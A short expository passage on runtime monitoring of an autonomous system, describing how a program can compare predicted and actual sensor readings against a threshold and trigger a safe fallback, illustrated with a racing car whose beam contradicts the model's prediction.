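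The program can make the same comparison while it runs, by predicting the next reading and raising an alarm if the actual one is more than δ away. On the racing car, a beam that showed open space where the model predicted a wall could have triggered the brakes. The alarm comes after the readings have diverged from the prediction, so the fallback has to be safe from whatever state the system has reached.
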